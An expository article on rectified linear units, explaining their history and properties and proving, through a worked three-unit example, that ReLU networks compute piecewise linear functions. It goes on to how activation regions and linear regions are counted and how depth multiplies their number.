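# Rectified linear units and the piecewise linear behaviour of neural networks

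## What a rectified linear unit is and why networks use it

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is one of the simplest components of an artificial neural network. It returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The name comes from electrical engineering, where a half-wave rectifier lets the positive half of an alternating signal through and blocks the rest. ReLU became common in deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, in the early 2010s, mostly because these networks trained well with it. Another advantage is that a network built from ReLUs computes a function made of flat pieces, and within each piece an exact linear formula gives the value of every unit. Researchers use this structure to prove what a network can output, to find the inputs that lead to a given output, and to explain a network's behaviour.

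### Units, weights and layers

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The inputs might be the brightness values of the pixels in a photograph, and the outputs a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Between the two sit the units, each of which does a small calculation in two steps. A unit first multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, written z:

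z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

The unit then applies a fixed function, called its activation function, to z and passes on the result, h. *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* (Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues, 2013) describes computing z and then h as a linear projection followed by a point-wise nonlinearity.

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the inputs, the second takes the outputs of the first, and so on. The layers before the final output are the hidden layers. If a matrix W holds a layer's weights and a vector b holds its biases, the layer's pre-activations for an input x are Wx + b. A map of this form, linear plus a constant, is called affine.

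Training sets the weights and biases. It usually starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. The gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the error with respect to each weight and bias, gives the direction of each adjustment. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, working from the output back towards the input.

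For a rectified linear unit the activation function is

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

so that ReLU(2.5) = 2.5, ReLU(0) = 0 and ReLU(−1.7) = 0. The unit is active when its pre-activation is positive and inactive otherwise.

A network small enough to work through by hand will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and three ReLU units:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and h1 = ReLU(z1)
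- z2 = x1 − x2 and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- s = h1 + h2
- z3 = s − 1 and h3 = ReLU(z3)
- y = s − h3, the output

For the input x1 = 0.2, x2 = −0.5, the first unit has z1 = −0.3, so it is inactive and h1 = 0. The second has z2 = 0.7, so it is active and h2 = 0.7, which gives s = 0.7. Then z3 = −0.3, so h3 = 0 and the output is y = 0.7. The last two lines of the definition make y the smaller of s and 1. When s is at most 1, h3 is zero and y = s, and when s is larger, y = s − (s − 1) = 1.

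Now remove the three ReLUs and let every unit pass on its pre-activation unchanged. Then s = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, h3 = 2x1 − 1, and y = 2x1 − (2x1 − 1) = 1. The network outputs 1 whatever the input. This is an extreme case of something general. Feed one affine layer into another and the result is

W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2)

which is again a single affine map, with the matrix W2W1 and a new constant. A hundred layers collapse in the same way. Without a nonlinear step between them, extra layers add nothing that one layer could not compute, and one affine layer cannot even compute the absolute value of a number.

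### Properties of the function

The graph of ReLU is two half-lines that meet at zero. The slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so a unit outputs either 0 or its pre-activation z. This can be written as h = a·z, where a is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. At z = 0 the graph has a corner and the derivative does not exist, but training software needs a value there. *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Nair and Hinton, 2010) takes the gradient to be 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z > 0, which agrees with the definition of "active" above. The choice does not affect the unit's output, since 0·z and 1·z are both 0 when z = 0.

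Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies the output by c, because a positive factor cannot change the sign of the input z: ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). The rule fails for negative factors: ReLU(−1 × 2) is 0, while −1 × ReLU(2) is −2. Nair and Hinton applied this rule to images. If the units have no biases, multiplying all the pixel intensities by a positive number α leaves every inactive unit inactive and multiplies the output of every active one by α, through any number of layers. They called this intensity equivariance and used it to decide whether two photographs show the same face. Their network compared the two lists of unit outputs by the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their overall size, so uniformly rescaling the pixels could not affect the result.

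This does not generally hold when the network has biases. Doubling the example input to (0.4, −1) doubles s from 0.7 to 1.4, but y rises only to 1, because the bias of −1 in z3 does not double.

The scaling rule also means that many sets of weights give the same function. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(10x1 + 10x2)/10 equals h1. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) lists this ill-conditioning of the parameters as a drawback of ReLU networks. Because weights can be rescaled this way, someone inspecting a network cannot conclude from a large weight alone that a unit matters.

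An inactive unit outputs exactly zero, where many other activation functions would give a small number, so deleting the unit would not change the network's output for that input. The unit also discards all information about how negative its pre-activation was. A second unit whose weights and bias have the opposite signs can recover this information, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). The sum of the same two terms gives the absolute value of z. Glorot and colleagues note that a ReLU network may therefore need twice as many hidden units as one whose activation function already has the required symmetry. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Rectifiers*, present a variant that outputs both max(0, z) and max(0, −z).

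### Dead units and related functions

The zero slope can stop a unit from learning. If training pushes the bias of z1 in the example network from 0 down to −3, z1 never exceeds −1, because x1 + x2 is at most 2, and h1 is zero for every permitted input. The gradient for that unit's weights and bias is then also zero on every example, so gradient descent cannot bring the unit back. Practitioners call such a unit dead. The usual cause is a learning rate (the size of the training steps) that is too high. A unit in a deeper layer may recover, because changes in earlier layers can alter its inputs.

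A unit that is active on every input is purely linear. Nair and Hinton looked for such units in a layer of 4,000, trained on images of toys, and found none. Most units were active on roughly 20%, 45% or 60% of the training images.

*Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models* (Maas, Hannun and Ng, 2013) introduced the leaky ReLU, a common remedy for dead units, in work on speech recognition. The leaky ReLU multiplies a negative pre-activation z by a small slope such as 0.01 instead of replacing it with zero, so some gradient always gets through. A maxout unit is more general. It computes several weighted sums of the same inputs and outputs the largest. ReLU is the case with two sums, one of them fixed at zero, and the leaky ReLU is the case where the two sums are z and 0.01z. Leaky ReLU and maxout units are both piecewise linear, so a network that uses them still computes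 a piecewise linear function.

The sigmoid, the traditional choice before ReLU, maps every number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. Softplus and GELU (the Gaussian error linear unit) are smooth functions that resemble ReLU. In the formula for GELU, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Function | Formula | At z = −1 | At z = 1 | Piecewise linear |
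|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Leaky ReLU | max(0.01z, z) | −0.01 | 1 | yes |
| Maxout of z and −z | max(z, −z) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.269 | 0.731 | no |
| Softplus | log(1 + e^z) | 0.313 | 1.313 | no |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | −0.159 | 0.841 | no |

GELU is close to ReLU when z is far from zero, but its graph is curved, so it is not exactly linear on any interval. Many language models use GELU or a similar function.

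### History

The function appeared in models of nerve fibres in the early 1940s, before the computers that made it useful. Householder (1941), in *A theory of steady-state activity in nerve-fiber networks*, assumed that a nerve fibre under a constant stimulus settles into an activity that is a linear function of that stimulus. Pitts (1942), in *The Linear Theory of Neuron Networks*, describes this assumption as linear increase above a threshold, which is a ReLU with a bias. Pitts added an upper limit beyond which the activity stays constant. He also gave each chain of fibres multipliers that are 0 or 1 depending on its state, much like the multiplier a above, and divided the space of possible excitations into compartments, each with one pattern of activity.

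Fukushima (1969), in *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements*, arranged rectified linear units in layers. He based the design on the visual systems of cats and monkeys, simulated the network on a digital computer, and meant it as a first step towards a machine that could read handwriting. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh, a similar S-shaped curve from −1 to 1) then dominated for decades. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, drew attention back to rectification. They tested several forms of it in image recognition networks, including max(0, z), and found that rectification improved recognition.

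Nair and Hinton derived ReLU differently, starting from the binary units of a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer probabilistic model that learns features from unlabelled data. A binary unit switches on with a probability equal to the sigmoid of z. If the unit is replaced with infinitely many copies that share its weights but have biases lower by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, the expected number of copies that are on is very close to softplus. A ReLU with some added noise approximates this with little computation. On NORB, a dataset of toy images with cluttered backgrounds, a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs misclassified 17.8% of the test images, against 23.0% with binary units. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, had already reached 7.2%, though without shrinking the images as Nair and Hinton did.

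At the time, deep networks were considered hard to train. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) investigated why gradient descent from random starting values did so poorly on them. The standard workaround was unsupervised pre-training, which fits each layer to unlabelled data before the whole network is trained on labels. Glorot and colleagues argued in 2011 that ReLU made this step largely unnecessary when labels were plentiful, and gave several reasons for preferring it.

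Glorot and colleagues' argument about gradients rests on backpropagation, which multiplies together the weights and the slopes of the activation functions along each path through the network. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so the slopes in ten layers of sigmoids shrink the gradient by a factor of at least a million, not counting the effect of the weights. Along a path of active ReLUs every slope is 1, so only the weights can shrink or inflate the gradient. They also valued sparsity, meaning that many units output exactly zero. With random initial weights, about half of the hidden units output zero on a given input. They thought this was closer to the brain, where by the estimate they cite 1 to 4% of neurons are active at once. ReLU also takes little computation, since it needs no exponential and software can skip the zeros.

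The tests compared ReLU with tanh and softplus on four image datasets. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, except on NORB, where they had two larger layers. Without pre-training, the networks misclassified the following percentages of test images.

| Dataset | ReLU | Tanh | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.57 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 50.86 | 52.62 | 53.20 |
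| NISTP (distorted characters) | 32.64 | 36.46 | 35.48 |
| NORB (toys) | 16.40 | 19.29 | 17.68 |

Pre-training lowered the tanh error on NORB to 17.66% but left the ReLU error unchanged at 16.46%. The comparison with softplus mattered because Glorot and colleagues had worried that ReLU's zero slope might block learning, and the slope of softplus is never zero. On NORB they also sharpened softplus step by step towards ReLU, and the error fell at every step. Their explanation, that hard zeros do no harm as long as some units in each layer stay active, remained a hypothesis because the experiments measured gradient flow only indirectly, through its presumed effect on error and sparsity.

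The units in the image tests were also not quite plain ReLUs. Glorot and colleagues flipped the sign of half the outputs to keep the average near zero, and added a penalty on large outputs that pushes more of them to zero. The sparsity they report, from 68% zeros on NISTP to 83% on MNIST, is partly due to that penalty. They also trained networks to predict star ratings from restaurant reviews, few of which had labels. A three-layer ReLU network had a typical error of 0.746 stars, against 0.774 for tanh. Pre-training did help on this task, since without it the ReLU network's error got no lower than 0.833.

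ReLUs became widely used after AlexNet, the network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky et al., 2012). AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first five guesses missed the right category on 18.9% of the test images, a considerably lower error rate than earlier systems had. Krizhevsky et al. used ReLUs to make training faster, and called them non-saturating neurons because their output does not level off for large inputs. Within a year, Zeiler and colleagues reported that ReLUs also made training faster and simpler in speech recognition.

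Glorot and colleagues also briefly mentioned that the network is easier to study mathematically because, once the input determines which units are active, the output is a linear function of the input.

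## Why every node is a piecewise linear function of the input

The remark by Glorot, Bordes and Bengio holds exactly for every node in a ReLU network, hidden or output. Its proof applies one simple step once per layer.

### The proof, layer by layer

The activation pattern of an input is a list with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. In the example network, the input (0.2, −0.5) activates only the second unit, so its pattern is 010. We now consider all the inputs that share one pattern, and go through the network from front to back.

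The pre-activation z of a first-layer unit is an affine function of the input everywhere. The unit outputs a·z, where a is 1 or 0 and is the same for all inputs with the same activation pattern. For those inputs, the output is therefore either z or the constant zero, both of which are affine.

A second-layer unit takes a weighted sum of these outputs and adds a bias. Its pre-activation is affine in the input because a weighted sum of affine functions plus a constant is affine. Multiplying it by a fixed 0 or 1 keeps it affine. By induction over the layers, every pre-activation, every unit output and the final output are affine functions of the input as long as the activation pattern stays the same.

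The result holds for all inputs with the pattern, however far apart they are. For the pattern 010, the example network's output is y = x1 − x2. The input (−0.3, −0.9) is some distance from (0.2, −0.5) but has the same pattern, and both the formula and the network give 0.6. A tangent to a smooth function, by contrast, is generally exact only at the point of contact and becomes less accurate with distance.

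*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) extends the argument to any activation function made of straight pieces. The pattern then has to record which piece each unit is on, and a single multiplier per unit may not be enough. The hard tanh function, for example, equals z between −1 and 1, −1 below that range, and 1 above it. A unit with z above 1 outputs 1, so its formula has slope 0 and constant 1. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) shows what happens if one ignores the constant. Dividing a ReLU unit's output by its pre-activation z gives the multiplier a, but for hard tanh above 1 the same division gives 1/z, which varies with z, rather than the slope, 0.

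### The formula in matrix form

The multipliers of one layer fit into a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 on the diagonal for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Applying ReLU to the layer's pre-activations is then the same as multiplying them by D. Write H1 and H2 for the lists of outputs of the two hidden layers in a network with three layers of weights:

H1 = D1(W1x + b1)

H2 = D2(W2H1 + b2)

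y = W3H2 + b3

Substituting the first line into the second and the second into the third gives

y = W3D2W2D1W1x + W3D2W2D1b1 + W3D2b2 + b3

The first term is a matrix times the input. The other three do not contain x, so together they are the constant. Each bias enters the network at its own layer, and from there on the same masks and weights multiply it as multiply everything else. With L layers of weights the formula becomes

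y = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D1 W1 x + c

c = b_L + W_L D_(L−1) b_(L−1) + … + W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … W2 D1 b1

*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) derives this formula by the same substitution and calls the result a local linear model. If a whole layer is inactive, its D is zero, so the matrix multiplying x is also zero and the output is constant across all inputs with that activation pattern.

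The example network fits the formula after one small adjustment. Its output uses s directly as well as through h3, so s has to travel through the second layer unchanged, with a permanent 1 on the diagonal. The second layer then has two entries, s and z3, and the matrices are

- W1 has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and b1 is zero
- W2 has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and b2 = (0, −1)
- W3 is the single row (1, −1), and b3 is zero

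For the pattern 010, D1 has diagonal (0, 1) and D2 has diagonal (1, 0). D1W1 has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Multiplying by W2 gives two rows (1, −1), D2 sets the second to zero, and multiplying by W3 gives (1, −1). The constant W3D2b2 is 0, so y = x1 − x2, as above. For the pattern 111, D1 and D2 are both identity matrices. W2W1 has two rows (2, 0), and W3 subtracts one from the other, so the coefficients of x1 and x2 are both 0. The constant is W3b2 = 1, so y = 1.

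Hanin and Rolnick use an equivalent formula without matrices. The coefficient of an input is a sum over all paths from that input to the output that pass only through active units, and each path contributes the product of its weights. For the pattern 110, two such paths start at x1, one through h1 and one through h2. Each contributes 1, so the coefficient of x1 is 2. The two paths from x2 contribute 1 and −1, which cancel, so y = 2x1.

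The masks depend on the input, so the formula does not turn the network into a single affine map. The method in *REALM* (2026) groups similar patterns into a few approximately linear regimes, and it relies on the fact that changes in the masks are the network's only source of nonlinearity.

### Which inputs share a pattern

The same affine formulas describe the set of inputs that have a given pattern, which is called an activation region. An active unit requires z > 0 and an inactive one z ≤ 0. Within the region each pre-activation is affine, so these are linear inequalities, one for each unit. For the pattern 111 in the example they are

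- x1 + x2 > 0
- x1 − x2 > 0
- 2x1 − 1 > 0

The third inequality uses the formula z3 = 2x1 − 1, which is valid only when the first two units are active. The first two inequalities guarantee that they are. For a deeper network, we write the list the same way, layer by layer, and each layer's inequalities determine the formulas for the next.

The inputs that satisfy each linear inequality form a half-space, which lies on one side of a hyperplane. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. A half-space is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. An activation region is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is also convex and has flat faces. It is therefore a polytope, though it may extend to infinity if nothing limits the inputs.

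Some lists of inequalities have no solution. The pattern 001 requires h1 and h2 to be zero, which makes z3 = −1, but it also requires z3 to be positive, so no input can produce it. Sudjianto and colleagues work through a slightly larger network on the same square, with first-layer units that switch at the same two diagonals and four units in the second layer. Where both first-layer units are inactive, the second layer receives only its biases, which are all −0.3. All four units therefore stay off, and that quarter of the square remains one region, while the opposite quarter splits into 11.

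The regions together cover the whole input space, and the formulas of neighbouring regions agree along their common border. On the border the unit that is switching has z = 0, so its multiplier makes no difference. In the example network, hold x2 at 0.2 and move x1 from −1 to 1:

- up to x1 = −0.2, all units are inactive and y = 0
- from −0.2 to 0.2, unit 1 is active and y = x1 + 0.2
- from 0.2 to 0.5, units 1 and 2 are active and y = 2x1
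- from 0.5 onwards, all three units are active and y = 1

At each of the three switching points, the formulas on either side give the same value (0, 0.4 and 1, in order), so the output never jumps, even though the slope changes from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street shows the kind of function that continuity rules out, with two flat pieces that do not line up where they meet.

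When a single unit switches, the output's formula changes by a multiple of that unit's pre-activation. In this example, switching on unit 2 changes y from x1 + x2 to 2x1, and the difference, x1 − x2, is z2. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) studies such relations in networks without biases. With one hidden layer, switching on a given unit changes the network's matrix by the same amount wherever the input crosses the unit's boundary. This need not hold in a deeper network. In the example, switching on unit 2 adds x1 − x2 to the output while unit 3 is inactive, but adds nothing while unit 3 is active, because any increase in s then increases h3 by the same amount and y = s − h3.

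### Why deeper boundaries bend

A first-layer unit switches where its weighted sum plus bias equals zero. The coefficients of this equation are the same for all inputs, so the boundary is a hyperplane. In the example, the two boundaries are x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, the diagonals of the square.

For a deeper unit, the coefficients depend on which earlier units are active. The third unit's pre-activation z3 is x1 + x2 − 1 where only unit 1 is active, 2x1 − 1 where units 1 and 2 are both active, and x1 − x2 − 1 where only unit 2 is active. The third unit's boundary therefore has three straight segments, running from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.5, −0.5), then to (0, −1). It bends at (0.5, 0.5), where it crosses unit 2's boundary, and at (0.5, −0.5), where it crosses unit 1's boundary. More generally, Hanin and Rolnick prove that for almost all weights and biases, a unit's boundary lies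 on a single hyperplane inside each region formed by the earlier layers, so it can bend only where it meets an earlier unit's boundary. Such a boundary is usually called a bent hyperplane.

*Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines a bent hyperplane in another way, as the set of all inputs that the earlier layers map onto a deeper unit's boundary. This helps to explain the bends, because that boundary is flat when plotted against the outputs of the layer just before it. In the example, z3 = 0 is the straight line h1 + h2 = 1 when plotted against h1 and h2. Neither h1 nor h2 can be negative, so inputs can only land on the part of the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The inputs that land strictly between these ends have both units active and lie on x1 = 0.5. Every input on the segment from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) lands on the single point (1, 0), because h1 is 1 and h2 is 0 all along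 it. The bent hyperplane therefore includes this whole segment, and it bends at (0.5, 0.5), where the segment meets x1 = 0.5.

Continuity prevents a second-layer line from stopping at a first-layer boundary when all first-layer units are off on the far side and the second-layer bias is −1, although the Jane Street post suggests that it may. In the left quarter of the example's square, the first two units are off and z3 is −1, so z3 is also −1 along the edge of that quarter and the line z3 = 0 never reaches it.

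A bent hyperplane can be disconnected or closed. A unit with z = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) − 0.5 switches at both x1 = 0.5 and x1 = −0.5, so its boundary is two separate lines. Adding ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2) to z turns the boundary into a diamond around the origin. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example with three units in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer boundaries are three lines that cut the plane into seven regions, and the second-layer boundary is a ring of six segments that passes through six of those regions.

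In one degenerate case, the boundary fills a whole region instead of forming a thin surface. If the bias of z3 were 0 instead of −1, z3 would be exactly zero throughout the left quarter of the square, where h1 and h2 are both zero. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness of ReLU neural networks* (2020) describes examples of this kind and notes that they have measure zero, so weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability 1. This guarantee does not cover networks whose biases all start at zero, because wherever a whole layer is inactive, every pre-activation in the next layer is exactly zero.

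### The region map of the example network

Hanin and Rolnick compute region maps by adding units one at a time. They evaluate each new unit's pre-activation at the corners of every existing region. If it is positive at some corners and negative at others, the unit's boundary cuts the region in two.

Unit 1 cuts the example's square along one diagonal, and unit 2 cuts both halves along the other, leaving four triangles that meet at the origin. In the left triangle, z3 is −1 at all three corners, so unit 3 makes no cut. In the right triangle, z3 is −1 at the origin and 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1), so unit 3 cuts it. Unit 3 also cuts the top and bottom triangles. This gives seven activation regions, one for each of the eight patterns except 001.

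| Pattern | Corners of the region | Share of the square | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1), (−1, 1) | 18.75% | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 |
| 010 | (0, 0), (0.5, −0.5), (0, −1), (−1, −1) | 18.75% | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 |
| 110 | (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) | 6.25% | 2x1 | 2x1 |
| 101 | (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) | 6.25% | x1 + x2 | 1 |
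| 011 | (0, −1), (0.5, −0.5), (1, −1) | 6.25% | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| 111 | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, −0.5) | 18.75% | 2x1 | 1 |

Each node has its own map of linear pieces, which depends only on the units before it. The pre-activations z1 and z2 each have one formula over the whole square. The sum s has four formulas, one for each of the original triangles.

### Activation regions and linear regions

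The last three rows of the table have different patterns but the same output, y = 1. The three regions share edges, so they form one connected piece on which the output follows a single formula. A linear region is a maximal connected piece of this kind. The example network therefore has seven activation regions but five linear regions.

Hanin and Rolnick point out that the literature often conflates linear regions with activation regions, although only activation regions are guaranteed to be convex. The linear region where y = 1 is not convex, because it contains (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) but not their midpoint (0.1, 0), where y = 0.2. Every node keeps the same formula throughout an activation region, but only the output is guaranteed to do so throughout a linear region. For example, h1 is x1 + x2 in one part of the y = 1 region and zero in another.

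Activation regions can merge for two reasons. One is a coincidence among the weights, as in the example, where s enters the output with weight 1 and h3 with weight −1. If the weight of h3 were −0.9, the output on the three regions would be 0.9 + 0.1s. Since s differs between these regions, all seven activation regions would then be linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick prove that such coincidences occur only for a set of weights of measure zero. For all other weights, two activation regions have different gradients if each has at least one active unit in every layer.

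That condition matters because regions can also merge when every unit in a layer is inactive. Suppose the example network's output were h3 alone. The output would be zero wherever unit 3 is off, so the regions 000, 100, 010 and 110 would merge into one, and small changes to the weights would not separate them.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six different definitions of a linear region in the literature. They are

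1. activation regions, including any that are too thin to have a volume
2. activation regions that do have a volume
3. convex pieces, using as few as possible
4. largest connected open sets on which the output follows one formula
5. largest connected sets on which it does, with their edges included
6. largest sets on which it does, connected or not

The example network has seven regions under each of the first three definitions and five under each of the other three. In other networks, all six counts can differ. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024), in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks*, illustrate the last distinction with a function that has a ridge between two flat areas where the output is zero. The two flat areas count as one region under the sixth definition and as two when regions must be connected.

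The confusion has led to mistakes in published work. Stargalla and colleagues cite a method that estimates the number of linear regions from the gradients at sample points. The method assumes that two points with equal gradients lie in different linear regions if the gradient at their midpoint is different. The points (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) are a counterexample. The gradient is zero at both and (2, 0) at the midpoint, yet both points belong to the y = 1 region.

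### Boundaries and other kinds of layer

An input exactly on a boundary has a well-defined output but may not have a well-defined gradient. Four activation regions of the example meet at (0.5, 0.5), and all four formulas give y = 1 there. Their gradients are (1, 1) for 100, (2, 0) for 110, and (0, 0) for 101 and 111. A unit with z = 0 counts as inactive by convention, so the point has the pattern 100 and training software returns the gradient (1, 1). This gradient is correct for a small step to the left, which lowers the output at a rate of 1, but wrong for a small step to the right, which leaves the output at 1.

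The convention can give a gradient that matches none of the neighbouring pieces. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 both units are inactive and the masked formula gives a slope of 0. Both units are off only at that point, which is why the first two definitions by Stargalla and colleagues can give different counts. Armenta notes that two networks that compute the same function can have different local matrices at such inputs. Many proofs therefore exclude the boundaries, as Hanin and Rolnick do by requiring every pre-activation to be nonzero. Gaines and Bi instead record the sign of each pre-activation as 1, 0 or −1. The point (0.5, 0.5) then has the signs 1, 0, 0, and the two zeros identify it as a corner where two boundaries meet.

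Practical networks also contain layers other than weighted sums followed by ReLU. Goujon and colleagues list several that keep the network piecewise linear: convolution, max and average pooling, skip connections, and batch normalisation once training is over. Their argument relies on the fact that adding, stacking or composing continuous piecewise linear functions gives another such function.

Convolution, the main operation in networks for images, applies the same few weights at every position. Each output is still a weighted sum of the inputs, so the proof applies to convolution too. For example, sliding the weights (1, −1) along four inputs is the same as multiplying them by the matrix with rows (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). Statements that hold for almost all weights, such as the one about different gradients, do not automatically apply to convolution, because matrices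 with this repeating structure form a set of measure zero among all matrices.

Max pooling outputs the largest value in a small group. For two values, max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), so a pooling step is a ReLU unit plus a linear term, and larger groups need several such steps. The last step of the example network uses the corresponding identity for the minimum. Armenta represents pooling more directly, as a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the largest value in each group, and includes this matrix in the product with the masks. The pattern then has to record which values are selected as well as which units are active. The regions remain convex because a ≥ b is one more linear inequality, and new boundaries appear where two values tie. Average pooling is linear and adds no boundaries.

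A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. On any activation region both are affine functions of the input, so their sum is affine too. If a layer adds its own input H to its result, its output is D(WH + b) + H, which equals (DW + I)H + Db, where I is the identity matrix. In the product formula, DW + I therefore replaces DW. For more complicated connections, Armenta, like Hanin and Rolnick, uses sums over paths, which work for any network without loops.

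Batch normalisation rescales each pre-activation by subtracting a mean μ, dividing by a standard deviation σ, multiplying by a learned factor g and adding a learned constant t. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch, so the output for one example depends nonlinearly on the others. After training, software normally uses fixed, stored values of μ and σ. The step is then affine, and one can absorb it into the previous layer by replacing the weights W with (g/σ)W and the bias b with g(b − μ)/σ + t. The result is an ordinary ReLU network with different weights and biases. With μ = 0.5, σ = 2, g = 3 and t = 0, for example, a pre-activation z becomes 1.5z − 0.75, and the unit's boundary moves from z = 0 to z = 0.5.

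## How many pieces there are, how they fit together and what depth adds

A network with n units has 2^n conceivable activation patterns, but they may not all occur. In the example network, which has three units, seven of the eight patterns occur. The difference between the number of conceivable patterns and the number that occur is usually much larger in bigger networks. The number that can occur depends on how many inputs and layers the network has.

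### Counting the regions of one layer

The boundary of a first-layer unit is a hyperplane, so a one-layer network with n units cuts the input space into regions along n hyperplanes. With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines. The nth line crosses the earlier ones in at most n − 1 points, which divide it into at most n segments. Each segment cuts one existing region in two, so the nth line adds at most n regions. Eight lines therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 37 regions, although eight units have 2⁸ = 256 conceivable on/off patterns.

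The same reasoning works in d dimensions, where the earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces and each piece cuts one region. The maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Almost all choices of weights and biases reach this maximum. With one input it is n + 1. With at least as many inputs as units it is 2^n, so every pattern occurs. A layer of 100 units that reads an image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and can have 2^100 regions, or about 10^30.

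### How depth multiplies regions by folding

Two units are enough to compute the tent map

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. In effect the layer folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its old length. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both land on 0.6, and later layers cannot tell them apart. If a second copy of the layer takes the output of the first, whatever it does to the folded interval shows up twice in the original one, the second time in mirror image. T(T(x)) therefore has four pieces, and each further copy doubles the number.

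Ten copies use 20 units and give 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. A single layer of 20 units gives at most 21 pieces, and a single layer with 1,024 pieces needs at least 1,023 units.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, used folding with several inputs. Split a layer of n units into d groups, one for each input, and let each group fold its own coordinate into n/d segments that lie on top of each other. The layer then stacks (n/d)^d small boxes on top of each other, and everything the later layers compute appears in each box. For L layers of widths n1 to nL, none smaller than d, some choice of weights gives at least

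(n1/d)^d · (n2/d)^d · … · (n_(L−1)/d)^d · [C(nL, 0) + … + C(nL, d)]

regions, with each n/d rounded down. Three layers of eight units on two inputs can therefore have 16 × 16 × 37 = 9,472 regions. One layer with the same 24 units has at most 301.

For an upper bound, we could multiply together the one-layer maxima, since each layer can cut every existing region at most that often. But this overcounts. Where only k units of a layer are active, the layer's output can vary in at most k directions, and the next layer has less to cut. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, took this into account. Their bound is the sum of the products

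C(n1, j1) · C(n2, j2) · … · C(nL, jL)

over all lists of whole numbers j1, …, jL in which each j is at most d, at most the width of its own layer, and at most n_k − j_k for every earlier layer k.

The example network has two inputs, a first layer of two units and a second layer of one. The terms with j1 = 0 add up to 2, those with j1 = 1 add up to 4, and the single term with j1 = 2 is 1. The total is 7, exactly the number of regions in the map above. The product of the one-layer maxima is 4 × 2 = 8, which is one too many because the third unit does not cut the left quarter of the square. For three layers of eight units on two inputs, the bound is 37³ = 50,653, so the true maximum for that architecture is between 9,472 and 50,653.

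### The typical number of regions

Networks that reach such numbers have carefully arranged weights. Hanin and Rolnick studied networks with random weights. They proved that, at the start of training, the average number of activation patterns in a bounded part of the input space is at most the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, up to a constant, whatever the depth. The constant depends on how tightly the random biases cluster and on how steeply the pre-activations vary with the input.

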